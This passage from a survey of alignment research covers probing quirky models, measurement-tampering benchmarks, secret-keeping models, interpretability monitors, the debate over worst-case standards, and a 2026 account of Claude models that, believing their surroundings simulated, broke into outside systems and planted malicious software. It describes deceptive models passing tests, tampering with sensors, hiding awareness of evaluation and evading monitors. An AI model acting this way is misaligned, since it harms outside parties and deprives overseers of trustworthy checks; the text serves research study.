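Results were better when the probe had some reliable labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model with Bob in its prompt was meant to accept a total whose first digit was one too high, such as 48 + 31 = 89. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

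The probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions, the equivalent of cases that people can check, and tested on Bob's hard ones. Because the truth and the answer the model is about to give always coincide on Alice's questions, a probe could have learned to detect either, but the two differ for Bob.

A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, a probe trained to match Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained with the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of that gap, scoring about 0.79, and closed 89% when the questions were no harder than those it had trained on. Probes in the middle layers of the network did best, and their outputs mostly matched the truth even when the model was about to give Bob's answer. The unsupervised methods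 were much weaker, with contrast-consistent search closing only 15% of the gap when trained on all the questions without labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach ARC had turned to after the ELK contest. They recorded the normal pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, although it had seen no examples from Bob beforehand.

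One recipe produced all 96 models, and the headline figures are averages, so the experiment does not test the worst case over learned models. The best method closed from 40% of the gap on a set of science questions to 92% on two other sets. These figures exclude two sets where the gap was too small to measure properly. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly. It may have added Bob's mistakes on top of an existing representation of the truth, and a model that had learned to deceive over long training could be organised differently. The experiment also did not reward the models for hiding the truth from a probe.

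### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a data set. Each example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three instructions check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. The robber might replace the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, while other lines of code alter the other two checks so that all three indicate a diamond.

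A model learns to predict the three measurements from the code. The task is then to turn this model into a detector that separates real diamonds from fakes, given 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted examples are fakes that pass all three checks, but the detector's designers don't know which. The paper has three more data sets of the same form. One contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has a profit target and may forge the bank's website instead of earning the money. Another concerns revisions to a text, and the last concerns computer functions that may pass every test and still be wrong.

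One technique uses tampering that only partly succeeds. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, someone has probably interfered with them. Researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activity in such cases, then use it to look for the same signs when all three sensors agree. Christiano had already given a worst-case counterexample to this approach, because successful tampering need not resemble failed tampering.

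It did fairly well on the data sets. It was the best technique on the stories and clearly beat the simple methods on the text revisions, but in both cases it performed well below a detector trained with the true labels. On the computer functions, no technique closed much of the gap to that detector. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the diamond results. In their discussion, all the techniques fall well short of the detector trained with the true labels, but in their summary table, four come close to it.

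The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, by hand or by instructing GPT-4, so no AI had learned to tamper to earn a reward. The scores are also averages over many fakes, but an AI searching for the plan with the best measurements needs only one fake that the detector misses.

### Recent attempts to make models reveal what they know

By 2025 researchers were training models to keep secrets and then testing ways to extract those secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever writing it. They recovered the word by working with the model's inputs and outputs and also by examining its internal activity, though only as a proof of concept.

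A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), followed in October. It added a model that obeyed an encoded instruction and one that acted on the user's gender while denying that it knew it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from whatever a given technique had extracted, to imitate a future in which the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. When the auditor asked directly, the best techniques, which used only inputs and outputs, raised its success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. Hardly any single technique worked for the secret word.

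The researchers think the internal tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, which may leave the tools nothing to read. They also corrected a mistake from an earlier draft, in which they had trained the secret-keeping models on little except their secrets. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' internal activity and made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. The advantage disappeared once the team mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Models that researchers train to have a known flaw can easily be simpler to examine than models that acquire the flaw on their own, and the same doubt applies to the earlier experiments with quirky models and planted tampering.

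*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary prose. The tool starts with two copies of the model. The first receives a snapshot of the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which is possible only if the description carries information about the snapshot.

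Anthropic used the tool before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the misalignment.

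The method closely resembles the most common prize-winning idea in the 2022 ELK contest. ARC's objection that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words applies here too, because training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they measured. This is encouraging evidence about those models, but a worst-case standard over learned models would also require a reason to expect the same result in the next model.

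Other tools are improving quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens", a tool that lists the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

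### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour, but this has proven difficult. A complete explanation would have given worst-case methods much of what they lack, because people could have looked for a dangerous mechanism instead of waiting for an input that triggers it. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises safety work that could be useful within about 18 months.

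He also gives practical reasons for the change. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning. This is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

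Google DeepMind's team had moved in the same direction a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the main reason for thinking the older aim is out of reach, which is that single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary faults in that model's design and in the tools of the time. After standard improvements to the design, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. He believes that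 people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is a weaker form of understanding than ARC sought but failed to reach for its 432-parameter network.

Anthropic runs monitors in production that use tools for turning a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

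## The dispute over worst-case standards for trained systems

People found KataGo's weakness and the injury classifier's gaps by looking for them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, takes up the separate question of whether such flaws matter in a system that nobody is attacking. Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing a mistake in one of his own arguments. He accepts worst-case reasoning in some situations, but thinks alignment researchers often take a reason for it that fits one situation and apply it to another.

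### When one flaw is enough

Suppose an AI chooses among a million plans, ten of which would do serious harm that human reviewers would not notice. If the AI chose at random, the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000, and reviewers who learned to recognise nine of the ten would reduce it to one in a million. But an AI that wants to do harm will search for the plan they still miss and use it, so learning to recognise the other nine achieves almost nothing. Against such an AI, Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that developers need a strong argument that no harmful plan would escape the reviewers' notice.

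Gradient descent has no aim of harming anyone, even if it sometimes produces a model that does, so the risk depends on how common such models are. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a deceptive model. A company that deploys the results of 100 runs has about a 9.5% chance of deploying at least one. A method that made deceptive models ten times rarer would reduce that chance to about 1%, so partial progress is valuable. Anyone who expects disaster therefore has to argue that deceptive models are common. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made such an argument, writing that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment.

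Both situations can arise in one project. Once training has produced a deceptive model, that model will look for a way to pass every later test, so tests that catch 90% of its possible tricks may hardly reduce the risk. But a training method that produces deceptive models a tenth as often reduces the risk by 90%.

This is awkward for the builder–breaker game, because the breaker does not have to show that training would often produce the bad model. But an opponent's search is only one of the reasons Shlegeris lists for assuming the worst, and another fits the game better. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

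| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to the objection |
|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for flaws | The action is unusual, but something is selecting for actions like it |
| Most of what training could produce is bad | The outcome is likely, so we should argue about the actual proportions |
| A solution to the hard case also works in easier ones | It may be unlikely, but a solution would work whatever the facts turn out to be |
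| Extra work has most effect in cases worse than expected | It is unlikely, but effort makes the biggest difference there |
| Many small dangers add up | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

Christiano's interest in unlikely cases, such as a predictor that is one tidy Bayes net, rests largely on the kind of reasoning cryptographers use. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. A scheme that works under this assumption also works when nobody is eavesdropping. If they find no such scheme, they learn that they must keep the eavesdropper out in some other way.

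The argument about extra work uses the logistic curve from Yudkowsky's second dialogue. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same progress is worth about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. People who think success is likely should therefore concentrate on cases worse than they expect, and people who think failure is likely should concentrate on cases better than they expect. On this argument, a pessimist like Yudkowsky has no reason to assume the worst.

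As an example of a small danger, Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins an AI's data labellers and poisons the training data. He thinks this is unlikely, but there may be a hundred dangers like it. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%.

The essay's answers commit the speaker to different claims, although one reader complained that the essay merely lists things to say when challenged. Someone who says that most possible models are bad is making a prediction that facts about training could refute, while someone who wants a general solution can admit that the scenario will probably never happen.

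### The comparison with computer security

Some of Yudkowsky's critics within alignment research think he took his intuitions from cryptography and rocketry, which they consider a poor guide to how easily alignment will fail. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm to its performance. Researchers can train copies of a model on different tasks, add up the changes to the weights and get one model that does several of the tasks. Making a network bigger, with no other change, often makes it more reliable. By contrast, a cryptographic protocol with two steps swapped will usually output nonsense or let an attacker in, and a rocket with twice the fuel and no other change may well explode.

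Their more important premise is that training normally has no opponent. A training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time will go on doing so because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it, whereas a computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop hardly any, because attackers adapt. Developers might improve on 99% by training several models and comparing them. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, at least two of them would have bad values about three times in 10,000. However, the models would share a method and much of their data, so one flaw could give all three bad values, much as one bug gave a thief all seven of Amber's keys.

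The critics also doubt that anyone can break an alignment proposal as decisively as an attacker breaks a cipher. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding an AI when people's faces, voices and body language showed happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Whether it would do so depends on disputed claims about what reward does to a learning system. Even experiments can leave such questions open. One researcher built an example, with only 16 dimensions, in which a self-reinforcing pattern took control of gradient descent. Someone else later raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that large networks are less prone to the problem, but researchers disagreed about what either result meant.

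Part of this argument fails. Schneier did not limit the security mindset to computers, so applying it to AI does not require AI to resemble a computer network. The evidence about swapped layers concerns average performance, and KataGo was superhuman on average but still had a fatal weakness. The critics accept that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, but they deny that the mere possibility of one makes today's training adversarial.

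Training can also exploit a flaw without any hostile intent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) considers "helper" models that assist in training or checking a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly provides its training signal, or to exploit any helper once it is aware of its own situation. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with the main system's objective, such as a tool that only inspects its internal workings. A developer may therefore need much more worst-case reasoning about a model that provides rewards than about an inspection tool.

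The critics are right that a method that works 99% of the time, and continues to, would be a great achievement, but it would be hard to know that a method had achieved this. If the other 1% of models behave well whenever someone tests them, behavioural tests will show a success rate of 100%. To find the true rate, researchers would need to understand what training produces or have a reliable way to examine the inside of trained models, and they have neither.

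### Agents with no reason to search for flaws

The AI in ELK's SmartVault searches for the plan that people will rate most highly, so it will tend to find plans that fool them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks such designs create the adversary that worst-case methods must then defeat. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he called a grading system that could withstand such a search "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

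Turner compares two schoolchildren. One cares only about how his mother would rate his behaviour, and the other cares about working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first child grows cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and would overrate time spent near the teacher. Eventually he stops working and looks for whatever argument would make her give him the highest possible rating. The second child has no reason to look for such an argument, because it would not help him work hard.

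The number of plans an agent considers matters too. Suppose one plan in a billion would trick the grader into awarding full marks. An agent that considers three plans will almost certainly not find one, but an agent that searches ten billion plans for the highest mark will find about ten and choose one of them. Turner observes that simple goals do not make the problem easier. An agent that wants a high mark for making diamonds, planting flowers or moving a strawberry has the same reason to deceive its grader. He infers that the fault lies in the design, since these goals have none of the complexity of human values.

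He also thinks an agent's values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. A fondness for sweets consists of thousands of small influences on what a person does, and someone who lost one of them would still like sweets. An agent that cares about diamonds can also have gaps in its idea of a diamond, as long as it isn't searching for them. If it can think about its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it, because being fooled would lead it to make fewer diamonds.

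Other researchers answered that this moves the difficulty into training. If people mistakenly reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures and will then pursue them with all its ability. The mother might likewise raise a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes increasingly hard courses and gets steadily worse marks. The programmer would say that the AI had exploited a gap in its training, but by the AI's own values it would have found an excellent plan.

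Turner thinks that giving sensible rewards in training is a much smaller task than grading every possible plan. An agent that makes 100 decisions with ten options each has 10^100 possible plans, whereas people might have to judge only a million training episodes. This is a strong argument against requiring good behaviour on every conceivable input from every kind of AI. But the worst case over learned models still matters, because the trainers need a reason to expect that a million sensible rewards will produce an AI that cares about diamonds. ELK's human simulator is an example of a bad model that can fit every reward the trainers gave.

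### Failure stories and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no observation could count against arguments like Yudkowsky's. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and were answering people who say their work will destroy the world. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences.

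Barnett and colleagues would accept evidence short of a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and they think Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not offer one. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training makes a model sound friendly whatever its aims, so friendliness proves little. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same suspicion could apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

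The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to be only pretending to be friendly, before anyone has seen how it behaves. If a friendly AI and a pretender would both behave well in 99% of conversations, good behaviour leaves the odds between them unchanged, even after a billion conversations, so the conclusion depends on the starting odds. Barnett and colleagues think pretence is implausible from the start, as most people would with the colleague. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them. Evidence about how training forms goals might settle the disagreement.

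Barnett and colleagues offer some arguments of that sort. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who enjoy ice cream although nobody could have predicted it. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like a person's upbringing, because gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, whereas natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Children who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitism. Barnett and colleagues consider all six distinctly human.

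One reader replied that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because people have selfish preferences that others don't share. Another defended arguments from logic, saying that if people can describe a deceptive strategy that present models are too weak to carry out, they have reason enough to worry about later models. This reader added that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible.

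The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker against failure stories in the builder–breaker game. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a disaster, so they need evidence that it is likely. A breaker only denies that the builder has shown a method to be safe in every case, and one plausible exception is enough for that. The breaker can also lose if added detail makes the story contradict itself. Some stories have been tested in experiments, such as the one in which Farquhar and colleagues' probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the truth. But the charge does apply to stories without details, such as the one Shah put to Christiano about an unspecified circumstance C, because that story would defeat any method and no result could count against it.

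### The limits of trial and error

Cars, aircraft and electricity became safer because engineers saw what went wrong and fixed it. According to Barnett and colleagues, OpenAI likewise made its language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching the problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, because developers will then get no second try. Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is that sharp. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a period of similarly intermediate power, when people can notice and correct mistakes.

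John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had answered this kind of argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He agrees that trial and error works well in most fields. If it works for AI, he argues, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Suppose trial and error has an 80% chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it works and 90% if it fails. Success then contributes 4 percentage points to the total risk and failure contributes 18, so about four fifths of the risk comes from the less likely case.

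This calculation leaves out how much research can achieve in each case. If a year's work would remove a tenth of the smaller risk but only a fiftieth of the larger one, it would save 0.4 points in the easy case and 0.36 in the hard one. A reader of the essay also objected that trial and error works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how quickly and clearly they reveal mistakes. Researchers can sometimes restate a problem to make it easier to test, as the ELK report did by asking for toy solutions and counterexamples.

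Rapid growth in ability is one of the best-known reasons to expect trial and error to fail. If developers need a year to find and fix a new type of fault, but release a much stronger model every four months, three more generations may have the fault before the fix is ready. A safeguard that works on the current generation may fail on a later one that is clever enough to get around it, and people may already depend on the later model when they find out. A deceptive model would cause trouble however quickly or slowly abilities grew, because it behaves well while people are testing it.

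Wentworth thinks there are simpler causes as well. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He argues that training an AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards faults that people overlook. Organisations have always created incentives to hide problems. He thinks this has not killed everyone because doing so was hard with twentieth-century abilities.

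Developers may also fail to ask the right question. Someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator may get one that works as promised and never think to ask whether it could become a bomb. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, and its harm appeared only after decades of wide use. Advice from another AI helps only people who can judge it. A medieval lord who knows nothing about gunpowder could not tell which adviser was right if one warned that it would explode and the other promised that the ceremony for making it would let him see distant places.

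None of these examples depends on a sudden jump in ability, so a long period of intermediate power would not remove the problem. The examples also don't show that worst-case methods would do better, because if nobody thinks to ask about bombs, the breaker may not think of it either.

### What the impossibility results cover

A different objection is that nobody could meet a worst-case standard, however much time they had. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) gives one result that applies directly to trained networks. It concerns how many correctly labelled examples a tester needs to be certain that a network computes exactly the intended function. For threshold circuits, a simple kind of network, one gate more than the task requires can make this number grow exponentially with the length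 of the input.

A threshold gate multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. With suitable weights, it outputs 1 on one particular string of bits and 0 on every other string. Adding one such gate to a correct circuit can produce a second circuit that gives the right answer on every string except that one, where the extra gate overrides the result. A tester who has not tried that string cannot tell the two circuits apart. Any string could be the exception, so the tester has to try them all. A 64-bit input has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

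Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The difficulty remains even if the tester tolerates a limited number of mistakes. If the tester instead accepts an error rate of 0.1%, far fewer tests are needed, but the network may still fail on about 1.8 × 10^16 of the 64-bit inputs. In their experiments, networks trained to recognise correct binary addition passed extensive checks but still contained errors.

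The theorem assumes that the tester sees only examples of what the network does. Someone who can examine the weights may find the extra gate without trying any inputs. So the result supports the distrust of testing that Yudkowsky and Christiano share, but it does not rule out the kind of inspection that ARC wants.

Inspection has already produced guarantees for very small transformers. The method in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which covers every possible input, verified a model 16 units wide with one attention head in two minutes but ran out of time on a slightly larger model with two heads. Large language models are thousands of units wide. The method also requires a property that a computer can decide, such as whether the input contains more « than », and nobody has defined harm that precisely. Engineers can verify some limited properties of larger networks. *Report on NSF Workshop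 on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of networks designed to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

Critics of verification also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces its short proof. Suppose a checker could always distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X and then does something harmful if X finishes. If running X is harmless in itself, the new program is unsafe exactly when X finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

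Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that no method can check arbitrary models for alignment after they are built, so developers should build alignment into an AI's architecture, along with a guarantee that the AI always stops.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that decides correctly for every program whether it is safe. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains. Mathematicians likewise prove theorems even though no procedure can decide which statements are provable. Some safe programs have no proof of safety, but developers can decline to run those, a policy that Yudkowsky's original plan for self-modifying AI relied on. A single pass through a network of fixed size always finishes, so the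 obstacle to checking it is the number of possible inputs, not the halting problem.

A theorem about prompts comes closer to a standard that people have proposed. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and the prompt as evidence about which part is producing the text. Suppose the odds of the bad part start at one to a million, and the bad part is twice as likely as the good part to produce each sentence of the prompt. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, because 2^20 is about a million.

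Within this framework, for any behaviour that the model has a chance of showing, there is a prompt that can trigger it, and longer prompts do so more reliably. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore fails the worst case over inputs. This conclusion depends on how well the mixture describes real models, and it covers only the model itself. A developer may still prevent the harm by limiting the length of prompts or having a separate system check the output. The theorem also does not rule out Christiano's main goal, a training method that does not produce a model with deceptive aims in the first place.

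The search for a worst-case solution may be useful even if one is impossible. Work on prover–estimator debate identified a property, stability, to look for in real arguments, and the human simulator gave experimenters a specific fault to test for. But the same researchers could have spent the time making common failures rarer. Shlegeris's distinction suggests that this is often worth more than someone looking for a guarantee would think.

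### The Claude incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.

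After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million of the records. But in Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rates differ so much because very few of the records involved comparable situations. Fewer than 2% contained even a possible sign of internet access. An average over all the records would have made the model look almost perfectly safe, although it usually behaved dangerously in one narrow class of situations.

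Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. This fits Wentworth's worry about not knowing what to ask. The incidents also weaken one argument made by Barnett and colleagues, who discount the strange behaviour that jailbreaks produce because they see no reason to expect adversaries to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs. In these incidents, an ordinary mistake created a situation that brought out the behaviour without any adversary choosing the inputs.

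In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the model classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed evidence that way in its reasoning in about 1% of cases. In one experiment, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% with stronger evidence, but it kept acting outside its permitted area about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it received a message saying outright that the system was live on the public internet.

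None of this amounts to egregious misalignment in Christiano's sense. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. People had told the models to attack something, the models lacked the cyber safeguards that come with the released versions, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how a model with hidden aims would act. Finding no such model in 481 million records is also weak evidence that none exists, because such a model would try to leave nothing suspicious in the records and because Anthropic used Claude to review those its first scan had flagged.

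What happened next gives Barnett and colleagues some support. Milder forms of the same recklessness had appeared in earlier Claude models, which fits their view that the most plausible risks have precedents. Anthropic added new tests and stronger monitoring, and in the recreated situation the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time instead of 80%. But Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour, and it is cautious about applying the lower figure to the real internet. Before every harmful action, the newer models wrote, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

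## Proofs, safety cases and outside review

Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of the 2026 incidents, and people who do not want to depend on a developer's interpretation of its own tests have looked for stronger evidence of safety. Some have returned to formal proof, because AI can now do much of the proving. Others ask the developer to write out its full argument that a system is safe and let outsiders look for flaws in it.

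### The return to proof

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called for a "security mindset" and for designs that stay safe even against hostile AI. MIRI had wanted an AI to prove that its successors would keep its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro instead want proofs about the programs and actions an AI proposes. They don't need to trust the AI that supplies these proofs, because a correct checker won't accept a false theorem, however clever the AI is. Proofs are hard to find, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but they are easy to check. The checker for one proof language, MetaMath, is 300 lines of Python.

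Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the hardware will not run it without that proof. They extend this to machines that act in the world, which would check each action against formal rules before performing it. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would all be blocked from operating because there would be no proof of safety.

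They did not expect most of the powerful programs in this world to be neural networks, whose workings they thought were too messy to verify. Networks would discover algorithms and proofs, and AI tools would turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Their claim is nearly true by definition if a guarantee has to be a proof, so the more important question is whether anyone can produce the proofs.

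*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, proposed a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

One example is a water tank with an automatic valve. In the world model, the level rises by at most one metre a minute when the valve is open and does not rise when it is closed. The specification is that the level never exceeds ten metres. Every minute, the controller checks the level and closes the valve if it is above eight metres. If the level is eight metres or lower at a check, it can reach at most nine before the next one. If it is above eight, the valve is shut and the level does not rise. So if the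 tank starts at nine metres or lower, the level never passes nine, however long the tank runs, which no amount of testing could establish.

Choosing nine metres as the boundary is the only step that takes thought, and anyone can check the boundary once somebody has proposed it. For a neural network that runs part of a power grid, an AI would search for a far more complicated boundary, and a small trusted program would check it.

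### Models of the world

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs cover only a model of the world. Even if every step of the proof is correct, the tank will overflow if rain falls into it or the valve sticks. Muehlhauser had made much the same point about cryptography in 2013, but Dickson applied it to the more ambitious proposals. He argued that a proof about the effects of a strand of DNA would seem to need a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that nothing like one exists.

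Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster in the model is at most one in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be about one in a thousand. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would hardly change that figure.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules grounded in it. He added that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design the ones they need so that verification is possible. His second point is stronger than his first, which readers disputed because engineers get from physics to a working device through approximations that they fit to experiments and that differ from field to field. One reader doubted that someone who knew only quantum theory could predict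 how water freezes under pressure.

Another reader, who likes proof-carrying code, accepted that programmers might one day prove a program secure against nearly all attacks. But it might still send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Ruling that out would require a model of every machine the program could reach, and proving synthetic DNA safe would require a model of the human body.

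The difficulty also resembles one from the ELK game. People have to write the specification in terms of the world model's variables, so the model needs variables they understand. Christiano and colleagues had argued that the best available predictor might contain no variable for "diamond". A model that people can read may therefore predict less accurately than the AI it is supposed to constrain.

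Omohundro, asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wanted software without security holes, ciphers that resist mathematical attack, and hardware that leaks no information and lets people limit how much computing an AI can use. Dickson's objection is weaker here because a program's designers can model the program exactly. But an AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, perhaps from a hidden site of its own. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem until all AI ran on verified systems.

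### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, took up the idea early. Dalrymple (2023) made the case for a funding area called Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the ambitious aim of the programme that followed, which was to build a "gatekeeper" AI. This AI would understand the risks that other AI agents posed and keep them within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

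In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for the programme, but now thought that ordinary models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled that training work and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof.

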